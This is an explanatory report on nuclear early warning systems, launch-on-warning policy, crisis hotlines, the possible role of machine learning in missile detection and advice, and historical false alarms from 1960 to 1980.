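# Nuclear early warning, crisis hotlines and the risk of AI-driven misperception

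## What early warning and hotlines are meant to prevent

Nuclear early warning uses satellites, radars, computers and staff to detect a missile attack in flight and report it to a country's leaders. A hotline is a standing direct link between two governments or militaries, by text, voice or both. Washington and Moscow set up the best-known one in 1963. Early warning is meant primarily to keep an attacker from achieving surprise. It must also help keep a government from retaliating against an attack that never happened, and hotlines are meant to do this too.

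According to the Congressional Research Service, a long-range missile fired from Russia reaches the United States in around 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine closer to the American coast might take half that. Unlike bombers, missiles cannot turn back after launch. Many land-based missiles sit in silos whose positions the other side knows, so a president who learns that hundreds of warheads are heading for those silos has a reason to fire the missiles before the warheads land.

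A leader who expects an attack, and doubts that the country's forces would survive it, may also want to strike before the other side has launched anything, and the other side's leader can reason the same way. The first unified US nuclear war plan, which President Eisenhower approved in 1960, included options for a pre-emptive strike, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified records.

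Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of systems that connects the sensors to the weapons. Leaders use it to learn of an attack and send orders to nuclear forces. In *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) count more than 250 components in the American version and describe its governing requirement as "always/never". Crews must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, whatever the damage around them, but no weapon may ever be launched or explode without such an order. The requirement is hard to meet because these two demands conflict.

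### How few minutes remain

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the American response to a Russian missile attack minute by minute. Bruce Blair was a launch officer for Minuteman, the US land-based missile, and later a persistent critic of its quick-firing posture. His schedule is an outside expert's reconstruction, not an official timetable.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
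|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust of the rising missile |
| By 4 | Warning teams report their confidence that North America is under threat |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and call in advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The commander of US nuclear forces briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; warning teams confirm the attack |
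| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 20 | The president gives an order and proves their identity; the Pentagon transmits the order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews verify the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

Detection, a first judgement and the briefing take ten minutes. Transmitting the order, checking it and launching the missiles from their silos take another ten. That leaves about seven minutes in between to decide, after a briefing of roughly one minute on the threat, the possible responses and the number of Russian civilians each would kill.

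Other estimates are similar or shorter. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis estimates that the president would have two to three minutes at best, after allowing time for the military to establish that an attack is under way and to fire. These figures assume that the earlier steps go to plan, but Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, both in exercises and in real events.

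The United States looks for confirmation of an attack from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, a rule known as dual phenomenology. Satellites report a launch almost at once, but radars detect an intercontinental missile only about ten minutes after launch, so any second confirmation arrives while the president is already deliberating. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) points out that a president under time pressure may order a launch before the radars have contributed anything.

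A missile launched from a submarine might arrive in 15 minutes. Detection and briefing would take ten, and Blair allows another five between the president's decision and the first launch, which leaves no time for deliberation. Officers could shorten some steps, but hardly by enough for the president to consider the decision carefully.

### Launch on warning and the case for it

Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. American officials often say "launch under attack" instead; during the Cold War the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically. The idea is about as old as nuclear missiles. In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a scientist advising the White House, told Eisenhower that infrared detection of Soviet launches could give the United States time to fire its own missiles before it lost them.

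The stronger argument for firing on warning is that it deters attack. If Soviet planners had to consider that their missiles might hit empty silos, they would gain little by attacking them. Harold Brown made this argument in 1970, and as defense secretary later that decade he supported adding the option to the war plan. Submarines added a military motive. The Strategic Air Command, which then ran US bombers and land-based missiles, described firing on warning in its history for 1968 as the best answer to submarine missiles aimed at the silo fields, the attack that would give the least warning.

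Critics inside the government attacked the launch-on-warning posture from the start. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, called it "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. William Odom, an army officer on the White House staff, argued in 1979 that the warning systems could not reliably establish that US silos were under attack, and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. According to one witness, Robert McNamara, defense secretary in the 1960s, said the United States would never launch on warning, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles.

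The main alternative, which McNamara's outburst pointed to, is a force large or well hidden enough to survive the first strike. The United States has had one for decades in its missile submarines at sea. Dumbacher stresses in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that a president may "ride out" an attack and retaliate afterwards with the surviving forces, and that the Biden administration's 2022 policy confirmed that presidents need not rely on launch under attack. Defenders of the option to launch under attack use the same point to argue that it does no harm, because a president can always wait and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. Opponents answer that a president who has the option may feel pressed to launch in haste, and that removing it would force the president to wait for better information.

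The dispute depends on how a president would behave in those few minutes, and it remains unsettled because no president has faced a full-scale attack. US policy has tended to leave the matter open on purpose. A directive President Reagan signed in the early 1980s rejected irrevocable reliance on launch on warning but required that Soviet planners remain unsure what the United States would do.

Other states have made similar choices. *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (Russian Foreign Ministry, 2024) lists "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions under which Russia could use nuclear weapons. China is working towards what the Pentagon calls an early warning counterstrike. According to *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026), US officials believe that Chinese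 satellites can detect an incoming missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert can reach a command center within three to four minutes. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI estimates that states keep between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all Russian or American.

### Two ways to be wrong

A warning system can fail by reporting a threatening launch when there is none (a false alarm, or false positive) or by not reporting a real attack (a missed attack, or false negative).

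Reducing false alarms tends to increase the risk of missing a real launch, and vice versa, because the evidence is always somewhat ambiguous. An infrared sensor in orbit detects rocket exhaust, but it also detects other heat and light. In September 1983, sunlight on clouds set off a Soviet alarm. If software scored every bright source from 0 to 100 for its likeness to a missile, an alarm threshold of 60 would catch nearly every real launch, along with a good deal of glare. A threshold of 95 would exclude most of the glare, but it might also miss a real missile that was partly hidden by clouds or was of a type the designers had never observed.

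US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, acknowledged in a 2011 instruction on missile warning that the relationship between the system's ability to do its job and its rate of anomalous reports "is adjustable", although the potential for such reports can never disappear (quoted in Hayes, 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*). The instruction sets different priorities for regional missiles and for attacks on North America. Regional missiles have such short flight times that commanders in the field want the earliest possible warning and accept more false reports to get it. A false report may mean that troops take shelter unnecessarily. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires warning to be unambiguous as well as timely, because the stakes are much higher.

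The harm each error could do depends on how a government plans to use the warning. Under launch on warning, a false alarm could start the war that the system exists to deter. A missed attack could destroy the country's silo-based missiles. That would be a disaster, but a state with missile submarines at sea could still retaliate. A government whose forces can survive an attack therefore has less reason to fear missing one and can demand more proof before it responds.

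Better evidence and more time can each reduce both errors at once. Better evidence can come from a sharper sensor or a second sensor of another kind. More time helps because a missile's path becomes clearer as it flies, and a patch of glare does not show up on radar ten minutes later, but the president has little time. Some attacks would also escape detection at any threshold. Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the US coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

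### What a hotline can add

Even a perfect sensor can show only when and where a missile was launched and where it is heading, not why it was launched. A crew may have fired without authority, or a test may have gone wrong. The launching country's government may know the reason, and a hotline lets it explain or lets the threatened government ask. Governments can also explain some launches beforehand by giving notice of missile tests and space launches, a practice known as launch notification.

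A government that had just launched a surprise attack would also call to say that the launch was an accident, because it would gain from every minute of hesitation. The message is easy to send whether or not it is true, so the receiver has to ask whether a liar would have sent it. It is more credible if the receiver can check it. Satellites and radars can test a claim such as "One missile, from this base, at this time, and no more will follow" within minutes. The sender can add credibility by handing over data that would help to shoot the missile down, which an attacker would want to withhold.

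An honest message can still be wrong, because in the first minutes after an accident a government may not know what its own forces have done. Messages from the other capital are also not always reassuring. Under Russian doctrine, the president may inform other states' leaders that Russia is ready to use nuclear weapons or has decided to use them.

The exchange also has to fit into the time available, and a reply that takes ten minutes to draft, translate and deliver comes too late for a decision about the silos. This suggests that direct contact may do more good in the hours or days before any alarm, when it can reduce the fear that makes striking first look attractive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports a related argument from a February 2026 roundtable, where one panelist said that diplomacy through human channels helps calm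 a crisis partly because it is slow.

### Where machine learning comes in

Machine learning is software that learns patterns from examples. In an older, rules-based program, engineers write the test themselves, such as flagging any heat source above a certain brightness that moves in a certain way. To build a learning program, developers instead collect many recordings and label each one "launch" or "no launch". The program predicts a label for each recording, and a training procedure compares the prediction with the correct label and adjusts numbers inside the program to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the program can sort new recordings. The most common design, the neural network, may contain millions or billions of these numbers, and even its makers have trouble explaining why it gave a particular answer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built with the same method, using huge quantities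 of text as the examples. How well any of these programs works depends on its examples, and Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, points out that nuclear crises have left very little data to learn from.

Such software could enter the nuclear system in three places. The first is launch detection, where it could help pick missiles out of sensor data and combine reports from satellites and radars. Computers already do much of this work. Austin Long, a nuclear policy specialist at MIT who wrote a background essay for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, expects machine learning to speed up the assessment. Long considers the added risk of a false alarm modest compared with the risk in the present semi-automated system, but gives no figures for either. Messmer is more cautious, arguing that faster analysis could give leaders more time to think but that a false positive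 from a program whose output cannot be explained could be devastating.

Software could also **advise people**. Presidents already have the "Black Book", a binder of strike options and reference material. Long imagines its contents moving to a tablet, followed by a program that guesses which information the president wants, and finally one that recommends a course of action with arguments for and against. Each step is small, but Long thinks each probably brings more risk.

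Finally, a machine could **act without a person's approval**. The Soviet Union came close to this with Perimetr, a semi-automated system that, once active, would enable a nuclear launch under certain conditions without further action by the leadership. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2022 US commitment to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

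A ban on automatic launch allows AI in detection and advice, and a person with full authority over the decision can still choose to launch based on false information. Dumbacher, who worked on the 2024 commitment while in government, sees inaccurate information entering the intelligence or command system as the key danger from AI.

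## How a missile warning is produced and checked

The most detailed public account of American missile warning is SI 534-16, the 2011 US Strategic Command instruction quoted earlier. The Nautilus Institute, a security research group, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act, and its director, Peter Hayes, published an analysis of it in July 2026. Strategic Command may have replaced the instruction, and the military has since retired some of the satellites it covers, but Hayes argues that the basic design still applies.

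Strategic Command divides warning into three stages. Detection means picking out an event, such as a missile launch or a nuclear explosion, from background noise. Discrimination means using the event's location and direction to work out whether it threatens US interests. Notification means telling command centers who launched what, when and where, by computer link or by voice.

### From the plume to the first report

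About a minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the heat of the rocket's exhaust against the cooler Earth. The main American warning satellites orbit about 22,000 miles up, at the same rate as the Earth turns. Each one therefore watches a fixed part of the globe continuously, according to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress.

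The satellite also detects many things other than missiles. Strategic Command lists the aurora, solar glare, interference and other satellites as sources of noise, and jet afterburners can show up too. Early American satellites detected the Soviet Backfire bomber so often that the military set up a project to use the data. If noise looks enough like a launch, the sensor system or its operator may send a notification to command centers. No adjustment can eliminate these anomalous reports, so the later stages have to catch them.

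One satellite gives only the direction of a missile, which could be anywhere along a line running out from the sensor. A second satellite at a different angle gives another line, and the missile is where the two cross. Repeating the calculation every few seconds gives its speed and heading. Strategic Command calls this stereo coverage, and for regional warning it rates an area "green" only when two sensors cover all of it. Stereo coverage also helps identify glare, since sunlight that reflects off a cloud into one satellite will usually miss the other. It does not help distinguish a harmless rocket from a missile, because both satellites detect a real launch.

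The satellites send their data through ground relay stations, including one near Menwith Hill in England, to a control station at Buckley in Colorado. A second control station can run in parallel, but only one is the primary at any time. Each message travels by two routes, a fast link for everyday use and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. Software at the receiving end has to delete the second copy, because otherwise one missile could look like two.

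Operators then "type" the event, or assign it to a class of missile, and release a report. They must also decide whether the missile is a threat. Strategic Command defines a threat broadly, as any missile that could endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or US forces, allies or national security interests. Scheduled American and Canadian launches have their own categories, so advance notice helps operators classify them. For an unannounced launch, the crew has only the launch point, the type and a heading that is not yet settled. A rocket carrying a satellite can look much like a long-range missile while its engines are burning.

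### Confirmation by radar

A long-range missile burns its engines for only three to five minutes. After that, the exhaust plume disappears and the warheads coast through space, too cool for the older satellites to follow. Radars detect them later, when they rise above the horizon.

A radar times the echoes of radio pulses, so it does not depend on heat as satellites do. Dual phenomenology relies on this difference, because a fault in a radar receiver would coincide with a bright spot over a missile field only by chance. Agreement between a satellite and a radar is therefore much stronger evidence than agreement between two satellites, which use the same method and may be wrong for the same reason.

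In 2011 the United States relied mainly on large radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England, and had one more in North Dakota. In December 2025 the U.S. Space Force accepted another, the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska, for operational use. Most of these radars also track satellites, and some guide missile defenses.

Strategic Command grades how much of a threat area each type of sensor covers. Red means less than 25 percent, yellow means up to 75 percent, and green means 75 percent or more. Even when infrared and radar are both green, up to a quarter of the area could lack coverage by one type of sensor, and a real missile launched there might produce only one kind of evidence. A commander who sees both green grades might wrongly assume that the two types of sensor would independently detect any launch.

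The rule has another weakness besides the late arrival of the radar data. Both data streams feed the same computers and screens, so a fault there can display an attack that neither kind of sensor has detected, as happened at the North American command center in 1979 and 1980.

### Who decides that it is an attack

The reports go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly from Colorado. Its missile and space staff compare the satellite and radar data with intelligence and other sources, then make a recommendation. The NORAD commander assesses whether North America is under attack and warns both governments. The staff also send their findings to Strategic Command and to the national command centers in the Pentagon and Canada.

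NORAD's authority covers only North America. Regional commanders report on attacks against US forces and allies in their areas, while Strategic Command assesses nuclear explosions in space and attacks on American satellites. If a command cannot make its assessment, perhaps because it has lost communications, Strategic Command takes over. This guards against having no assessment in a crisis, but officers far from the region may have to judge an event without the local knowledge that would explain it.

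As concern rises, officers bring more senior people onto a conference call. The 2011 instruction refers to National Event and National Threat conferences, but the Cold War procedure is easier to reconstruct because Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater described it to the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1980. Duty officers used a missile display conference to evaluate a possible threat. If they could not dismiss it, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior commanders, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and crews could begin to protect their forces, for example by starting bomber engines. A missile attack conference would have added the president, but by 1980 nobody had ever convened one.

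The steps filter out most events before they reach anyone with the power to retaliate. Hayes cites figures from the late 1970s and early 1980s in which only six events reached a threat assessment conference. But each step takes time, and the other side can see the protective measures that go with it. Bombers that start their engines because of a false alarm look the same to an adversary as bombers preparing to attack.

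A separate network of satellite sensors watches for nuclear explosions. Strategic Command requires an assessment of every detonation, even if officers have already confirmed earlier ones. A confirmed detonation is the firmest evidence of an attack a president could receive, but a president who intends to launch on warning cannot wait for it.

### When the computers fail

Crews can run much of this chain by voice. If the data lines or the central computers stop working, staff at the sensor sites use a procedure called "voice tell", reading the details of each event to the Missile Warning Center in a fixed format. If the United States lost both of its main satellite ground stations, crews would switch to a contingency mission with its own rules for classifying events, releasing reports and passing them on by voice. The released text does not describe how that would work.

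Hayes suspects that part of the answer is "walkers", officers who move between consoles to collect information and sort out discrepancies. This is an inference, but the job would be useful even on a normal day. An officer who has just spoken to the radar crew may know that the crew's screen is empty while the main display shows an attack.

Strategic Command expects performance to decline during a war. Some parts of the system only have to work until an attack destroys them, while others have to keep working throughout the war, with what the instruction calls "predictable and graceful performance degradation". As performance declined, leaders would receive information later and less often.

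The requirement that strategic warning be unambiguous still applies. Hayes considers it misleading, and possibly delusional, to base procedures on that assumption, because real information usually arrives degraded. A defender could reply that "unambiguous" sets a standard for what crews may release, and that the standard should be strict. The danger is that a president who receives a report released under that standard may be more certain of it than the crew who wrote it.

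### Regional warning accepts more errors

For shorter-range missiles, commanders in the field accept a faster but less certain warning, which they call "assured" warning. The name is confusing because "assured" means that troops will be warned quickly, not that the missile is certain to be real.

The Theater Event System, a network formally separate from strategic warning, produces theater missile warnings. In 2011 it included ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan that received data directly from satellites. The first unit to detect a launch opens a voice conference and tells listeners to stand by for a missile launch report. It then gives the number of launches, the nearest country and, where local rules require it, the areas at risk. The unit polls the listeners one by one, and if someone does not answer, the operator says "Nothing Heard" and moves on.

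The Missile Warning Center listens to the same call, and its staff decide whether the event is real. They then give a summary that includes the worst case and identifies anything they know to be false. Most of this checking happens after the people in danger have been warned, whereas in strategic warning most of it happens before the alarm reaches senior leaders. Warning people first makes sense when the response is to put on a helmet and run for a shelter.

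In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile message, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to a single action, although a false report would do the most harm in a crisis. The change saves little time. It also removes little protection, because the same person takes both actions, so the second action prevents accidental releases but not errors of judgement.

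When a unit finds that it has sent a false report, it must immediately send an event cancellation message and announce the cancellation on the voice conference. If it has reported the same missile twice under different track numbers, it must also cancel one of the messages. If a fault keeps producing false data, the unit can shut off its own transmissions. Cancelling a message does not undo what people have already done in response, so the value of the procedure depends on how quickly someone notices the mistake.

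The instruction also calls for cancelling a false report but counts a real missile that no operator reports as "mission failure", so an operator who is unsure has good reason to press the button. This is probably the right incentive for regional warning, but it would be a poor one for a warning that might lead to nuclear retaliation.

### How an error can cross over

The two warning systems have different standards but share equipment. The control station at Buckley processes data from the same satellites for both, then sends regional reports over one network and strategic reports over another. If a software update there shifted the calculated position of every launch by a hundred miles, both networks would carry the same mistake, and an officer who compared them might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

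People can also pass on errors. Strategic Command warns operators against reporting a regional missile as the wrong type of event, because the type "prompts certain actions at the operational and strategic levels". Regional stations can also send warnings directly into Link 16, the data network that American and allied forces use to share a picture of the battlefield. This gets warnings to air defense crews sooner, but it adds places where a false report could enter or spread.

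Hayes argues that this coupling has made the system more dangerous than its Cold War predecessor. The regional commands of the 1980s were loosely connected, so a mistake in one tended to stay there. Now an event in one region could reach a centralized system within seconds. The number of events has also grown. A crew at Buckley might see between six and 20 missiles on a quiet shift, while combatants in recent wars have fired hundreds in a day.

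The argument is plausible, but Hayes does not cite a case in which a regional false report set off a strategic alarm. Such a report would still have to pass NORAD's assessment, and if it described an attack on North America, radar would show no missile track. The greater risk may be that a false report of a missile heading for an American base could lead local commanders to disperse their forces or strike back with conventional weapons, creating real military activity for the other side's warning system to detect.

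### The satellites and software in 2026

The equipment behind this chain is changing quickly. In September 2026 the Space Force retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, which had watched for missile launches since 1970. Each satellite carried an infrared telescope that scanned the Earth as the satellite spun (The Space Review, *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 4)*). The program had 23 satellites in all (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). The satellites also detected Iraqi missiles in 1991, along with forest fires and volcanic eruptions.

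| System | Orbit | Size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Support Program | Geosynchronous (about 22,000 miles) | 23 satellites over its life | Retired |
| Space Based Infrared System | Geosynchronous and highly elliptical | 10 satellites and hosted sensors | Main system in service |
| Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared | Geosynchronous and polar | 2 of each planned | First satellite complete |
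| Medium-orbit warning and tracking | Medium Earth orbit | 24 to 36 planned | First launch due in spring 2027 |
| Proliferated Warfighter Space Architecture | Low Earth orbit | 616 planned, including communications satellites | Launches under way |

The immediate successor is late. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), Lockheed Martin finished the first Next-Generation satellite in January 2026, four months behind plan, and a crowded launch schedule then delayed its launch until at least October. Testers had found many anomalies in the flight software, and the subcontractor worked around the clock in response.

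The future of the polar satellites is less certain. They matter because the shortest routes between Russia and the United States cross the Arctic, which satellites above the equator see only at a shallow angle. GAO lists launches for September 2028 and September 2030. But the Space Force asked in April 2026 to end the program, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Proposes Canceling Polar Missile Warning Program* reported. Since 2021, the Space Force has been moving towards large numbers of smaller, cheaper satellites in lower orbits.

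Losing one of several hundred satellites in low orbit to an enemy attack would hardly matter, while losing one of ten would open a large gap. Satellites closer to the Earth may also be better at tracking hypersonic missiles, which can maneuver and do not follow the predictable arc of a ballistic missile. But each satellite can watch a given place for only about ten minutes before it passes over the horizon, so the system has to hand off tracking from one satellite to the next. The satellite's speed also makes it harder to separate a target from the clutter below.

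The low-orbit satellites will also do more of the detection themselves. According to GAO, a processor on board will search the raw images for possible missiles, work out the position, motion and brightness of each, and send the result to the ground as a standard message. This saves time and bandwidth. But if the crew receives only the finished track, without the images, they will have less evidence to examine when they suspect the processor has made a mistake.

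Both newer constellations face delays. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the medium-orbit system's first launch has slipped from late 2026 to spring 2027 because a key component remains unproven. GAO found that the agency building the low-orbit system had overestimated how ready some of its technology was, and that military commands did not know when or whether they would get the planned capabilities.

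The Space Force is building a ground system called FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution) to process data from old and new satellites in one place. Space Operations Command accepted the second version in September 2025 for a squadron at Buckley. According to Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, the work there supports regional operations, and FORGE should also support the squadron responsible for the nation's round-the-clock warning by early 2027. Its satellite control software will take until 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025).

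FORGE will therefore extend the sharing that worries Hayes. It may also change how dual phenomenology works. The Space Force wants to add data from the ground radars so that the software can match an infrared detection to a radar track, which would give operators a better track sooner. But operators can use one kind of sensor to check the other only if they can still see the data from each separately. If the software merged the data first and displayed a single result, one software fault could undo the benefit of having both.

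### Russia and China

Russia also combines infrared satellites with radars, but its satellites have been less dependable. The last of its Soviet-designed satellites had stopped working by early 2015, and Russia had to rely on radar alone for most of that year. It launched six replacements, called Tundra, between 2015 and 2022. Their elongated orbits keep them high above the northern hemisphere for much of the day.

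A chain of large radars, most of them Voronezh models, covers the approaches to Russian territory. A radar cannot detect a missile that is still below its horizon, so when the satellites fail, Russian leaders lose much of their warning time. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged one of the radars, at Armavir in southern Russia. A conventional war can therefore weaken a country's nuclear warning without either side intending it.

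Russia, like the United States, keeps many warheads on high alert. President Putin described a launch-on-warning policy in 2018, when he said Russia would use nuclear weapons only once its warning system had established that missiles were heading for its territory. If Russia waited for an attack to land, it would have fewer weapons left to retaliate with than the United States would, because it usually keeps fewer missile submarines at sea.

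China developed early warning much later. For decades it kept most of its warheads in storage, separate from the missiles, and relied on some of them surviving an attack, so it had little use for a warning that arrived minutes before the first explosion. It now has infrared satellites in geosynchronous orbit and large ground radars, and Putin announced in 2019 that Russia was helping it build a warning system. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. Those missiles are much easier to find than mobile launchers, so China has more reason to fire them before they are hit.

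The detection times that US officials attribute to China would be close to American ones, but they don't show how often the Chinese system is wrong. American and Russian crews have had decades of false alarms to learn from, while China has published no comparable record. Mistakes also matter particularly to China because its government promises never to use nuclear weapons first. If it launched on a false warning, it would break that promise while believing it had kept it.

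### Other nuclear states

No other nuclear-armed state is known to have its own working constellation of missile warning satellites. Britain has the closest substitute, since it receives warning data from the United States and hosts an American-built warning radar at Fylingdales. France tested two small infrared satellites between 2009 and 2011 but did not follow them with an operational system. Britain and France each keep a missile submarine at sea, so neither needs to decide how to respond before a warhead lands. Israel has its own radars and receives warnings from the United States, mainly to defend against conventional missiles.

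India and Pakistan have radars for air and missile defense, but a missile could cross from one to the other in well under ten minutes, so even a perfect sensor would leave their leaders almost no time to act on a warning. Both countries have traditionally kept warheads apart from missiles, which protects against a hasty launch. India's missile submarines and its newer missiles in sealed canisters make that separation harder to maintain.

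North Korea has no known warning satellites, and its leaders have reason to fear that an attack would kill them before they could respond. A law it adopted in 2022 calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not specify how anyone would confirm that such an attack was under way.

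## What past false alarms revealed

Outsiders have learned most of what they know about warning system failures from a handful of false alarms, six of which illustrate the main ways an error can start. In 1960 and 1983, sensors detected something natural and computers classified it as missiles. In 1979 and 1980, American screens displayed attacks that no sensor had detected. In 1995, Russian radar crews tracked a real rocket but did not know that it carried scientific instruments. In 2018, an official in Hawaii mistook a drill for an attack and warned the whole state.

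| Date | False report | Cause | Duration | How far it went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | Dozens of Soviet missiles | Radar echoes from the Moon | Brief | NORAD |
| November 1979 | Mass attack, with over 200 submarine missiles | Test data on live displays | 6 to 8 minutes | Threat assessment conference |
| June 1980 | From 2 to 2,020 missiles, changing at random | Failed computer chip | 32 minutes on 3 June, 17 on 6 June | Threat assessment conference (3 June only) |
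| September 1983 | Five American missiles | Sunlight on clouds | About 5 minutes until the duty officer rejected it | Soviet command levels above the duty officer |
| January 1995 | One missile, perhaps from a submarine | Norwegian research rocket | 24 minutes at most | President Yeltsin |
| January 2018 | Missile heading for Hawaii | Official misunderstood a drill | 38 minutes | The public |

### Moonrise and sunlight

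On 5 October 1960, a US missile warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported dozens of incoming missiles. The radar, built to look across the Arctic towards the Soviet Union, had been running for only a few days. NORAD went to its highest level of alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. Officials later worked out that the radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway.

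The echoes were real. A radar of this kind sends a stream of pulses and calculates an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds, and by then the radar has sent more pulses. If the computer matches the echo to a later pulse, the object appears to be a few thousand miles away instead of a quarter of a million.

In 1960 the United States had no missile warning satellites to check the radar warning against, so officers had to find other reasons to doubt it. They knew the equipment was new. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was also in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made a Soviet attack on North America unlikely at that moment. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), officials quickly understood that the warning was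 false. Engineers then adjusted the radar's processing to reject echoes from the Moon. The two governments had no hotline yet, and neither is known to have contacted the other about the alarm.

Sunlight reflected off high clouds caused the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983. Soviet satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against the blackness of space. That night the Sun, a satellite and the clouds lined up, and the computer classified the reflected light as rocket exhaust. It reported the launch of one Minuteman missile, then four more.

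The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was a software engineer who spent most of his time refining the system's algorithms, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). His work gave him good reason to know that the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. He later said that he decided within about five minutes that the alarm was false and told his superiors so. His main reason, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that an American first strike would have involved a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellites. Ground radars, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

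The decision to launch was never Petrov's, although many retellings credit him alone with preventing a nuclear war. The computer automatically sent its alarm up the chain of command, which ran from Petrov's command center to the headquarters of the early warning forces, then the Air Defense Forces, then the General Staff. Officers at any of the higher levels could also have doubted an attack by five missiles and checked the radars.

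Soviet plans also left more room for error than the popular story assumes. Soviet forces were built mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. If the General Staff had believed the warning, it would at most have issued a preliminary command preparing the forces for a later launch. The missiles would not have been launched until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory. Moscow has released little about these procedures, so outsiders cannot be sure that its leaders would have followed them under stress.

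Petrov's judgement still mattered. He did not know how his superiors would react, and relations with Washington were at their worst in years because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September. If he had confirmed the launch or said nothing, the officers above him would have had one less reason to question the computer.

The Soviet government did not tell Washington about the alarm, which became public only in the 1990s. According to a semi-official Russian history, the defense minister and the system's chief designer exchanged stern words. Later Soviet satellites in geosynchronous orbit watched the same missile fields from another angle, which made glare easier to recognize.

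### Attacks that existed only on screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The computers automatically passed the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed. The Pentagon's command center convened a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

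The missiles came from a simulation. According to the National Security Archive, software for testing NORAD's new computers had somehow moved onto the live warning display. Newspapers instead blamed a staff member for loading the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. In March 1980 he told the Air Force chief of staff that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

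The most detailed account is a secret memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, recommended that the president see it. Brown wrote that officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed problems within a minute, because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars were tracking no missiles. Brown wrote that it took under six minutes to reach a firm judgement. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* counts eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's formal assessment.

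Accounts differ more seriously on what the nuclear forces did. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that no US nuclear force raised its alert level. The New York Times reported a low-level alert at missile bases. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but he was writing in secret, within two weeks of the event, about something Carter could easily check. His account is probably more accurate, and the story of the bomber crews may come from events the following June.

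The best-known anecdote about the incident may come from a different alarm. Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski. The missile counts and the time of the first call fit the alarm of 3 June 1980 at least as well.

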